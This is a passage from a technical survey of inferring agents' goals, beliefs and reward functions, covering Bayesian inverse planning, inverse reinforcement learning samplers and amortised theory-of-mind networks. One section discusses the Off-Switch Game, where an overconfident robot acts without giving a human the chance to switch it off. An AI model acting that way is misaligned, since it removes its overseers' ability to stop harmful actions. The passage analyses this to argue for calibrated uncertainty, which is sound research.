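Chandra and colleagues compared both methods at 10 samples per goal, using their own method with 1,000 samples as the reference. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and reference probabilities. It ranges from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

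| Task | Error of rejection sampling | Error of backward tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with two possible starts | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Grid with any start | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Maze, agent holding no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Lettered blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

The paper describes the method as up to 30,000 times more efficient than earlier work, the ratio of 300,000 samples to 10. But the earlier researchers may have drawn many more samples than they needed. On the same kind of grid, rejection sampling was fairly accurate with 10 samples. Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the number of samples, so about 60 rejection samples would probably have matched backward tracing. The advantage is much larger in the blocks task, where even 1,000 rejection samples sometimes included no usable path. Ten samples are not really enough for backward tracing there either, since an error of 0.358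 means over a third of the probability is on the wrong words.

The maze results also depend on the choice of reference. The error of backward tracing in the maze rises from 0.108 to 0.410 when it is measured against 10,000 rejection samples instead. The two references must therefore differ by about 0.3 on average, most likely because 10,000 rejection samples are too few in the maze. The researchers confirmed that the two methods agree when each uses 25,000 samples, but only on an open 4-by-4 grid.

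When states are continuous, rejection sampling can't work because a simulated path has zero probability of passing through exactly the observed state. Backward tracing avoids this problem, but it requires a way to find which states could have come before the observed one. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, Chandra and colleagues had to train a neural network to approximate the physics in reverse.

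The observer still needs new samples for each goal, because agents with different goals take different paths. The total is 30 samples for three gems and 8,000 for 800 possible words. Chandra and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using MCMC to move between goals instead of evaluating them all. This would still give a valid posterior, because the likelihood estimates are correct on average and MCMC can use such estimates in place of exact likelihoods.

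### Agents that may be wrong

An observer who sees every step still can't see what the agent believes. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student looking for lunch on a campus where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots. The student walks past the Korean truck and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. The student probably wanted Mexican food and hoped the Mexican truck was behind the building. An observer who assumed the student already knew where the trucks were could explain the detour only as a series of mistakes.

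Baker and colleagues model the student's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent doesn't see the state directly but receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. The agent's belief assigns a probability to every state, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The agent chooses actions that suit its belief, including some that are useful only for gaining information.

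The observer has to infer the belief and the goal together because each affects what the actions say about the other. Suppose that a gold gem is behind a locked door, and that the agent thinks the key is in a box at either the left or the right end of a corridor. A silver gem lies in the open at the right end. The agent starts in the middle and steps left. With β = 1 and equal priors:

| Goal | Where the agent thinks the key is | Probability of a step left | Posterior |
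|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Left | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Gold | Right | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Silver | Left | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Silver | Right | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The probability that the agent wants the gold gem rises from 0.5 to 0.81, and so does the probability that it thinks the key is on the left. If the observer instead knows that the key is on the right and assumes that the agent knows this too, a step left has probability 0.12 under both goals, so the observer learns nothing about the agent's goal.

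### How the hypotheses multiply

With more goals and hiding places, the table grows quickly. Suppose there are five goals and one key, which may be in any of four places:

| What the observer has to infer | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| The goal | 5 |
| The goal and the place where the agent thinks the key is | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| These two and where the key really is | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 |
| The same, if the agent may be unsure | 5 × 20 × 4 = 400 |

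The last row assumes that the agent's probability for each place is a multiple of one third, which allows 20 beliefs. If the agent always knows where the key is, as *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* assumes, the agent's belief matches the true state and only 20 hypotheses remain. The observer can then also learn about the world from the agent's actions. For example, if the agent needs a blue key and walks past a box, the box probably doesn't contain one.

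Each hypothesis also requires more planning than before. Even with two possible states, the agent's belief can be any probability between 0 and 1, and a complete plan has to cover all of them. Finding the best plan for a POMDP is intractable in general, although approximate solvers can handle some problems with millions of states. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) gave each of the three trucks one of seven possible reward values, so their model needed an approximate POMDP solution for each of 343 reward functions.

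### Belief-space inverse planning

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, avoid solving the POMDP. Their algorithm, a variant of Sequential Inverse Plan Search, calculates the cost-to-go as if the agent knew the state, then averages over the states that the agent considers possible:

cost-to-go of an action under a belief = the sum, over possible states, of the agent's probability for that state × the cost-to-go of the action in that state

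If the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the key is on the left, and a step left leads to a trip of 5 moves if the key is there and 7 if it isn't, the average trip is about 5.7 moves. The algorithm puts these averages into the Boltzmann formula. When the agent looks into a box, the algorithm removes every state that contradicts what the agent saw.

The algorithm saves computation by reusing shortest paths. Ying and colleagues tested it on mazes with four gems and keys hidden in two or three boxes. They allowed only beliefs that divide probability into three equal shares, which may fall on the same arrangement of keys or on different ones. Three possible arrangements allow 10 beliefs and 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 hypotheses. Nine arrangements, which gave the largest number of hypotheses in the tests, allow 165 beliefs and 4 × 9 × 165 = 5,940 hypotheses. But for any given action, these hypotheses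 need only 4 × 9 = 36 path costs, because changing the belief only changes how those costs are averaged.

The algorithm checks every hypothesis, so its posterior is exact for this agent model. It took about 0.1 seconds per action with 120 hypotheses and up to 20 seconds with the largest sets. An assistant that has to keep up with a person could therefore use it only on the smaller problems.

The averaging formula assumes that the agent will learn the true state immediately after its next action, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Suppose the key is equally likely to be five squares to the left or five to the right, and a sign one step up from the start shows which. A sensible agent reads the sign, because this takes 7 moves, whereas guessing takes 10 on average. But the formula gives a cost of 6 for a step left or right and 7 for a step up. At β = 1, it predicts that the agent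 will go to the sign with probability 0.16, compared with 0.79 under a full POMDP solution. An observer using the formula would probably treat reading the sign as a mistake, or as evidence that the agent wanted something else in that direction.

The formula also makes poor predictions about unsure agents. Without the sign, an agent with no idea where the key is should pick an end and keep walking. But its average distance to the two ends is the same everywhere in the corridor, so the formula predicts that it will step left or right with equal probability. Under this prediction, five steps in a row to the left have a probability of only 1 in 32, compared with about 1 in 2 for an agent that is certain the key is on the left. The observer may therefore conclude that the agent is confident when it has only guessed.

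These errors matter less in the mazes that Ying and colleagues used, because looking for a key and fetching it usually take the agent to the same box. The limit of three shares also causes errors. With nine possible arrangements, the algorithm can't represent an agent that considers all of them equally likely. More shares would reduce this error, but using ten would increase the number of possible beliefs from 165 to 43,758.

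Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't scale easily to large sets of beliefs, and suggest sampling the hypotheses instead of listing them. Another option is to simplify the beliefs. *MMToM-QA* (2024), which tests whether AI systems can infer people's goals and beliefs from video and text, includes a model that treats the agent's beliefs about different objects separately. If ten objects each have four possible locations, there are over a million possible arrangements, but separate beliefs need only 40 probabilities. However, the model can't represent links between objects, such as when an agent believes the scissors and the tape are in the same drawer but doesn't know which one.

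Baker and colleagues propose alternating between inferring goals and inferring beliefs. The observer could start by assuming that the student thinks every arrangement of trucks is equally likely, infer the student's preferences from the whole walk, and then use those preferences to infer the student's initial beliefs. With 20 possible preferences and 20 possible beliefs, one round would take 40 evaluations, while evaluating every pair would take 400. But if the observer keeps only the best answer at each stage, a wrong guess about beliefs can lead to wrong preferences, which then seem to confirm the guess.

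## Inferring a whole reward function instead of picking a goal

Someone choosing lunch may like Korean food a little more than Mexican, hate queues, and accept a longer walk if it isn't raining. A single goal can't express these trade-offs. The food-truck model needed 343 reward functions to cover seven values for each of three trucks. Covering seven values for each of 100 squares would take about 10⁸⁴. An observer can't list that many, so it treats the reward function as a set of real numbers, one for each state (or for each action in each state), and its posterior is a probability density over all such sets.

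Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out this version of the problem. Bayes' rule keeps the form it had for goals:

P(rewards | actions) ∝ P(rewards) × the product, over the observed steps, of exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over every available action a′

The Q-values here depend on the candidate rewards and on a discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

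The prior can express what kind of preferences the observer expects. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states hardly matter to the agent. For an agent that pursues goals, they suggest a Beta prior, which makes rewards near the top or bottom of the range more likely than middling ones. In a dungeon game, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, since a detail such as whether a door is locked makes no difference to an agent that is picking up treasure.

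### Why each sample needs planning

To turn the right-hand side into a probability density, the observer would have to divide it by its integral over all reward functions, which is hard to compute. MCMC avoids this because it uses only the ratio between the densities of two reward functions, and the integral cancels. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, works like this:

1. Pick a random reward function from a grid of evenly spaced values. Solve the planning problem to find its best policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state.
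2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid, for example by raising the reward of one square by 0.1.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards.
4. If any action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy chooses, improve the policy until no such action is left.
5. If the proposal has a higher posterior density than the current rewards, move to it. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio of the two densities.
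6. Record the current rewards and go back to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 are the planning, which is necessary because changing one reward can change the value of many other states. If the observer raises the reward of a café, every street leading to it becomes more valuable, which changes the probability of each move the agent made on those streets. PolicyWalk saves some work in step 4 by starting from the old policy, which usually needs only a few corrections. But step 3 still requires computing the values of all the states, and the observer may have to repeat it for thousands of samples.

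Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof assumes that no reward is larger than about 1/N. At the same β, smaller rewards mean smaller differences between Q-values, so the agent in the model acts almost at random and its actions carry little information. Raising β to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially with N. Ramachandran and Amir say the assumption is no real restriction because the observer can scale the rewards back up afterwards, but this doesn't make the actions more informative.

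Planning is a much bigger problem when there are too many states to list in a table. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training a neural network to play a video game can take hours, and this kind of sampler would have to do it thousands of times.

Some new samplers still plan inside the loop. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) infers several reward functions at once from a mixture of agents, running 100 rounds of value iteration each time it needs Q-values. On a 10-by-10 grid with 20 short paths from two kinds of agent, 500 passes of the sampler took 134 seconds and sorted the paths perfectly. In a shorter test of 100 passes, dividing the paths among eight processors made the sampler 4.79 times as fast as on one, but the score for sorting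 the paths fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The score fell because each processor had adjusted its own copy of the reward functions, and the program no longer treated the copies as the same.

### Working backwards from Q-values

Recent methods avoid the planning by starting from the Q-values and calculating the rewards:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected value of the highest Q-value in the next state

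This is the Bellman equation solved for the immediate reward, which is the return minus the part that comes from the next state onwards.

Suppose an agent can be in a left room or a right room, and can stay or move to the other one. Let γ be 0.5.

| Room and action | Reward | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left, move | −1 | 1 |
| Right, stay | 2 | 4 |
| Right, move | −1 | −0.5 |

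To compute the Q-values from the rewards, value iteration has to find the value of staying in the right room forever. Its successive estimates are 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, and it takes nine rounds to come within 0.01 of the true value, 4. With γ at 0.99, the true value is 200 and the same accuracy takes nearly 1,000 rounds.

Computing rewards from Q-values takes one subtraction per row. The highest Q-value is 1 in the left room and 4 in the right room, so the reward for moving right is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, and the reward for staying in the right room is 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.

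A sampler can use this to avoid planning, by proposing new Q-values instead of new rewards. Suppose the observer has seen the agent move from left to right once, β is 1, and the prior for each reward is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sampler proposes raising the Q-value of that move from 1 to 2, which raises the likelihood from 0.62 to 0.82. The four rewards become −0.5, 0, 2 and −1.5, which are 0.78 times as probable under the prior as the old ones. Overall, the new values are 1.02 times as probable as the old ones, so the sampler accepts them.

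Equal steps in Q-values don't always correspond to equal volumes of reward functions, so the sampler multiplies the density by a determinant to correct for this. The determinant changes only when the best action in some state changes, so it cancels in the example.

The trick works when there are as many unknown rewards as Q-values and the rewards can take any value. It helps little when the goal comes from a short list, because randomly proposed Q-values would almost never imply rewards that match a goal on the list.

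### Sampling without planning

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into a sampler called ValueWalk. Because ValueWalk doesn't have to plan at each sampling step, it can easily calculate how the posterior density changes with each Q-value. It uses these slopes in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that can propose distant points that are still likely to be accepted.

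Successive MCMC samples resemble one another, so the fair measure of speed is the time per effective sample, meaning the time it takes to gain as much information as one independent sample would give. In seconds:

| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.4 |
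| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of about 13 in that speedup, and working with Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. PolicyWalk would need almost three days to produce 1,000 effective samples, and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' posteriors on the smallest grid and found no significant difference.

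ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by sampling the weights of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. This took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Afterwards, the system took less than a millisecond to choose each action using the inferred preferences. But if the observer sees the agent do something new, it has to do more sampling to update the posterior.

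Other methods avoid planning by using additional data. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the observer has records of earlier agents whose reward functions are known, such as doctors who wrote down what each treatment was for. To judge a candidate reward function, the observer looks up agents with similar reward functions and checks whether they acted like the new agent in similar states. This suits cases with few observations of the new agent, as long as the earlier records include agents with similar preferences.

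Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum's *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) uses people's judgments about which of two recorded performances is better. The likelihood depends only on the total reward along each recording, which is a simple sum. Their method sampled tens of thousands of reward functions in minutes on a laptop, and a follow-up, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), sampled 200,000 for Atari games. But the method needs someone to compare performances, and an observer watching one person in a kitchen has nothing to compare.

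### One estimate of the Q-values

Chan and van der Schaar replaced sampling with variational inference. Their method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, and the other outputs a single estimate of each Q-value. Training maximises the sum of three terms:

- the log-probability of the observed actions, given the Q-values
- minus the distance between the reward distribution and the prior
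- λ (lambda) times the log-probability that the reward distribution gives to the rewards implied by the Q-values

The last term connects the two networks through the Bellman equation, so AVRIL never has to plan. It took one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

Chan and van der Schaar applied the method to intensive-care records with one entry per patient per day. It was more accurate than the other methods they tested at predicting whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. The reward it inferred for ventilation also rose when a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, as one would expect.

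AVRIL keeps only one set of Q-values, although many sets fit the same behaviour. In the two-room example, adding 3 to both Q-values in the left room leaves the probability of moving right unchanged but raises the implied reward for staying there from 0 to 1.5. The true posterior includes both possibilities, but AVRIL's distribution is usually much too narrow because it constrains the rewards to match its single set of Q-values.

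The width of the inferred reward distribution depends on λ. Bajgar and colleagues tested this in 2026 on a grid of nine squares. With λ at 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five squares where it should have been between 40 and 64. At 0.5, the uncertainty nearly vanished everywhere, and at 0.1, the distribution returned to the prior. The apparent confidence therefore came mostly from the value of λ, which the user has to choose, and the original paper gives no rule for choosing it.

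### A joint distribution over Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues' own method, Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), is also variational, but it learns a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values and derives the rewards from that. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. The more alike two embeddings are, the more strongly their Q-values are correlated in this distribution.

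The correlations matter because actions reveal differences between Q-values much better than they reveal the values themselves. Suppose the observer's estimates of two actions' Q-values each have a standard deviation of 10. If their correlation is 0.995, their difference has a standard deviation of only 1. The observer can then be fairly sure which action the agent prefers without knowing either Q-value precisely.

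To calculate the rewards, QVIRL needs the distribution of the highest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so the method uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. Clark's approximation calculates the exact mean and variance of the maximum of two Gaussian variables, treats that maximum as Gaussian, and repeats the step with each remaining action. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler option is to use the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. In this example, that gives a mean of 0, which undervalues the next state and so overestimates the reward. Bajgar and colleagues found that the simpler option still works well in most cases.

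The likelihood also needs an approximation, because there is no known formula for the average Boltzmann probability over uncertain Q-values. QVIRL divides each difference in mean Q-values by

√(1 + 3β²σ² ÷ π²)

where σ is the standard deviation of that difference. It then uses the ordinary Boltzmann formula. For example, if one of two actions is better by 2 and β is 1, the agent chooses it with probability 0.88 when the observer is certain of the difference. If σ is 3, the probability falls to 0.74.

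QVIRL makes this correction separately for each observed action, even though all the actions depend on the same unknown Q-values. Its training objective is therefore only similar to the standard variational objective, and the accuracy of the resulting posterior has to be tested.

### How accurate the posterior is

Bajgar and colleagues tested it on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. Each square had its own reward, and a random action replaced the agent's chosen one a tenth of the time. The observer saw five paths of up to five steps from an agent with β = 2, and so saw the agent in at most 25 of the 64 squares. For comparison, ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from the true posterior.

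| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| True action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted actions (total variation) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return from acting on the average inferred rewards | 75 | 71 | −22 |

A method is calibrated if its 90 per cent intervals contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. QVIRL's intervals did. AVRIL's missed the true reward almost half the time, even though the researchers had chosen the λ that worked best on ten other grids and adapted AVRIL to use the known layout.

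The last row shows how well a second agent does under the true rewards when it acts on the inferred ones. Zero is the return from acting at random and 100 is the best possible return. QVIRL came close to ValueWalk, and AVRIL did worse than acting at random.

QVIRL does less well in the third row, where its predictions of what the agent would do next were almost as far from ValueWalk's as AVRIL's were. Intervals can contain the truth at the right rate on average even if they are poorly placed in particular squares.

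The test also gave the observer the same prior and β that had generated the data, so it measures how closely QVIRL follows Bayes' rule when the model of the agent is correct. A person's preferences may not follow the prior, and a person's β is not known in advance.

QVIRL was weakest on unlikely but serious outcomes. Bajgar and colleagues also used each method to choose a cautious policy, one that maximised the average return in the worst tenth of cases under that method's posterior. They then scored these policies on the worst tenth of cases under ValueWalk's posterior. QVIRL's cautious policy scored 49.7, barely above the 49.0 for its ordinary policy, and its return under the true rewards was 67, down from 71. ValueWalk's cautious policy scored 62.1. The gap may be partly because QVIRL uses a Gaussian, which is symmetrical, while some of the true posteriors have a long tail of very low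 rewards.

### Larger worlds

ValueWalk is too slow to provide a reference in larger environments, so the tests there mostly measure how well a second agent performs the task. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, and on a simulated motorway, QVIRL reached expert level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. The others caught up after 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three on the motorway.

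QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. After learning from 20 recorded games of Pong, it scored 19.7 points on average, while AVRIL scored −5.2. IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that gives no measure of uncertainty, scored 20.0. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, AVRIL 658 and IQ-Learn 740.

Predicting the expert's individual moves was harder. In Pong, QVIRL's average log-probability for the expert's moves was −2.09, far better than IQ-Learn's −12.43 but worse than the −1.79 from giving all six possible moves equal probability. An agent can play Pong well without predicting the expert's moves, because many moves make no difference while the ball is far away. The Atari results show that the method can run at this scale, but they don't establish that its beliefs about rewards are accurate there.

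*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also fits a distribution over rewards by variational inference, but it uses a penalty based on stochastic dominance (a way of comparing whole distributions of outcomes) where QVIRL uses the Boltzmann likelihood. The spread of its distribution therefore has a different meaning, and comparing it with ValueWalk's posterior wouldn't directly test its calibration.

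### What overconfidence costs

An assistant that is too sure of someone's preferences may take risks on their behalf. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, the observer knows the reward of every square on a small grid except one. A single demonstration leaves it unclear whether the agent avoided that square or just had no reason to enter it. The shortcut to the goal goes through the unknown square. On the average inferred reward, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the way round 5.2, so an assistant that considers only the average takes the shortcut. If it subtracts two standard deviations to be safe, the shortcut is worth only 2.7 and it goes round. If it also underestimated the standard deviation by a factor of ten, the same subtraction would give about 7.5 and it would still take the shortcut.

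Overconfidence also makes it seem pointless to consult the person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can act at once or first give a human the chance to switch it off. The paper shows that the robot has a reason to give the human that chance if it is unsure what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational.

Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth 1 to the human on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the human would stop any harmful action. Acting at once is worth 1, while letting the human decide is worth about 1.76 because it avoids the harmful cases. If the robot instead believes the standard deviation is 0.3, letting the human decide gains it less than 0.0001, so it would act alone to avoid even a slight delay. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because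 a robot that always asks is too inefficient to be useful. The robot therefore needs an accurate standard deviation rather than a deliberately large one.

### Choosing what to observe next

Sometimes the observer can ask for a demonstration that starts from a particular state, for instance by putting a driver into a chosen situation in a simulator. Choosing that state well can make a few observations far more informative, but to do so the observer has to know what it is unsure about.

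*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in an earlier method that requested demonstrations where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. If the grid contains a jail that the agent can't leave, all actions there are equally good, so the expert chooses among them at random. The method may then keep requesting demonstrations in the jail forever and learn nothing.

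They propose choosing the start that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the rewards the most. Daniel Brown and colleagues instead choose the start where the current policy might plausibly fall furthest short of the best one. When the aim is to act well, Bajgar and colleagues suggest asking about states where the current policy may be making a serious mistake. For this approach, they proved a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to find a near-optimal policy with high probability. It was the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes, though it covers only finite sets of states and actions.

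All these criteria depend on the posterior. In the random grids, QVIRL learned almost as much as ValueWalk from up to 30 requested demonstrations, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, where each request produced ten steps, choosing starts with either the information criterion or the potential-loss criterion worked much better for QVIRL than choosing them at random.

### What remains difficult

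QVIRL learns nothing useful about parts of the world it has no data on. The expert's path covers only a small part of the world, and an assistant most needs to know how unsure it is about the rest. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding auxiliary data, such as recordings of a beginner or runs in a simulator. These don't have to show good behaviour, only which states exist and what follows from each action. A robot in a new kitchen would have to collect this data or already have a model of kitchens.

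In continuous environments, QVIRL also needs a setting for how much weight the prior gets relative to the observed actions. On a finite grid, Bayes' rule determines this weight, but with continuous states the method can compare the rewards with the prior only at a sample of points.

The user also has to choose β. Bajgar and colleagues trained QVIRL on four kinds of agent, from random to optimal, and tried all four values of β on each. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the best actions more accurately when β understated the agent's reliability. With more demonstrations, using the correct β mattered more. Overall, a β that was slightly too low did less harm than one that was too high.

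Training also takes time. Outside Atari, each run took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core. Pong took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor, and Space Invaders took about seven hours. This is acceptable for lasting preferences, such as how a particular driver trades speed against comfort, because the system can learn them overnight and use them for months. But the training is specific to one agent. If a robot started from scratch when a guest began searching the kitchen drawers for scissors, the guest would probably find them before the robot had its first posterior.

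## Training a network to infer goals in one pass

QVIRL trains a new network for every agent, so most of its computation happens after the observer meets that agent. The designer can instead train one network before the observer meets any agent, using thousands of simulated agents with known goals, to predict an agent's goals from its actions. A single pass through this network then gives an approximate posterior for a real agent. Researchers call this amortised inference because it spreads the computation used for training over many later uses.

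### Learning from simulated agents

To make a training example, the designer draws a goal from the prior, draws a situation such as a maze, and runs a planner to produce the agent's actions. The network receives the situation and the actions, and outputs a probability q(goal | actions) for every goal. Training adjusts the network to maximise

the average, over simulated agents, of log q(the agent's true goal | its actions)

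In the corridor at β = 1, 88 per cent of the simulated agents that step left want goal A. If the network gives A the probability q after a step left, its average score is 0.88 × log q + 0.12 × log(1 − q). The score is −0.69 for q = 0.5, −0.56 for q = 0.99 and −0.37 for q = 0.88. The network scores highest when q matches the true frequency, even though each training example is labelled with only one goal.

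The same holds in general. Grouping the simulated agents by what they did gives

average score = the average, over actions, of the sum, over goals, of P(goal | actions) × log q(goal | actions)

= a constant − the average, over actions, of KL(P(goal | actions) ‖ q(goal | actions))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second line measures how far q is from the true posterior. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The constant doesn't depend on q, so the best possible network outputs the true posterior.

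Each simulated agent plans for one goal, and if the agent has hidden plans or false beliefs, the simulator draws one set of them at random. The method never computes a likelihood, so it avoids the long sum over hidden plans and beliefs that made exact inference so slow.

### When the training pays for itself

Training is a start-up cost, and it pays off after

number of queries = training cost ÷ (planner's cost per query − network's cost per query)

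The observer from the first section needs five seconds per action to plan for 100 goals. If a network needs a hundredth of a second per action and ten hours of training, it makes up for its training time after 36,000 ÷ 4.99, or about 7,200 actions, which is 360 tasks of 20 steps. Simulating 100,000 tasks for training data, at a twentieth of a second of planning per step, adds nearly 28 hours and raises the number to about 27,000 actions.

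A robot that lays one table will never reach that number, but a company that sells 10,000 robots will reach it on the first day. The network can be worth training even if it never saves as much computation as its training used, because an assistant can't use an answer that takes five seconds to arrive.

### ToMnet

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, the best-known early system of this kind. It has three parts. The character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to make an embedding, a compact description of that agent. The mental state net does the same for the current episode so far. The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take, and the squares it will visit.

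The first test used agents that ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how evenly they are spread. They called the agents that shared a value of α a species. For such simple agents Bayes' rule has an exact answer:

P(next action is x) = (number of times x was observed + α) ÷ (number of observations + 5α)

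After seeing an agent move left once, an exact observer expects another move left with probability 0.96 if α is 0.01, and 0.25 if α is 3. Networks that had each trained on 1,000 agents of one species learned to approximate these probabilities. A network trained on both species also learned to infer which species an agent belonged to. One action gives no evidence about the species, but five identical actions make the α = 0.01 species about 100 times as likely as the other.

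Further tests used agents with goals. Each maze had 11 by 11 squares and four objects, and each agent had its own preferences and planned by value iteration. From an agent's behavior in one maze, ToMnet could predict which object the agent would take in a new one. When a fifth of the agents were heavily penalized for walking, ToMnet could tell the two kinds apart from a single path. If the agent had walked a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would look for orange again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would probably do so again.

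ToMnet predicts behaviour and doesn't have to output a goal or a reward function, although in the simpler mazes the agents' embeddings visibly clustered by favourite object. It can also pick up patterns its designers didn't know about. Among agents that had learned to search mazes without memory, it separated those that followed the left-hand wall from those that followed the right. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, using a single model to predict several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers.

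### Agents that reason about each other

Amortisation saves more computation when one inference requires simulating another. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which Alice wants to put two of ten blocks side by side, which gives her 45 possible goals. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, and has to infer her goal from her moves. An observer who wants to know whether Bob is helping must simulate his inference about Alice at every step, and each further level of "she thinks that he thinks" multiplies the computation again.

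Jha and colleagues train one recognition network per level, starting at the bottom. The first learns to infer the goals of agents like Alice, who act without considering anyone else. They then use that network in place of Bob's reasoning, so they can simulate agents like Bob with little computation and train the next network on them. They don't use the networks' answers directly because the answers are too inaccurate. The network for Alice's goal was right only about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing, but that difference is enough for the correction described at the end of this section.

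### Separate outputs for desires and beliefs

An embedding mixes everything the network has learned about an agent, so researchers can't change a single belief in it and observe the effect. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with separate outputs for what a pedestrian wants and which places the pedestrian believes are open. The part that predicts the destination takes only those outputs and the current path as input.

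They simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations of six kinds, such as places to eat. All 24 were open, but a pedestrian could wrongly believe that up to five had closed. The network trained on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, with the true desires, beliefs and destinations as labels. For comparison, the researchers ran Bayesian inverse planning with a Boltzmann likelihood and a prior based on each pedestrian's past visits. The table gives the percentage of walks for which each method ranked the true destination first:

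| Share of the walk seen | Network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| 50% | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| 60% | 40.6 | 38.1 |
| 100% | 55.6 | 93.1 |

The network did slightly better than the planner in the middle of the walk, where past habits matter most, and much worse at the end, when the pedestrian is standing at the destination. The network averages over every position on the path, so the last one has little effect, whereas the planner identifies the only destination for which the route makes sense.

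Predictions for new pedestrians were just as good, at 56.9 per cent for complete walks. The network scored 51.9 per cent on combinations of false beliefs that were absent from its training data. A similar network scored 43.6 per cent on that test. It was trained on the same labels, but its destination predictor could bypass the belief and desire outputs.

### Training without labels

Recordings of real people lack the true goal labels that a simulator provides for every agent. Two systems from 2026 replace these labels with a requirement that the inferred mental state explain the behaviour.

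Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, studied survey data from people who had lived through wildfires such as the Kincade and Marshall fires. The model tracks six yes-or-no beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", which change over time and influence one another. A network q proposes the beliefs behind each action, and training maximises

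the average under q of log P(action | beliefs) − KL(q(beliefs | observation, action) ‖ P(beliefs | previous beliefs, observation))

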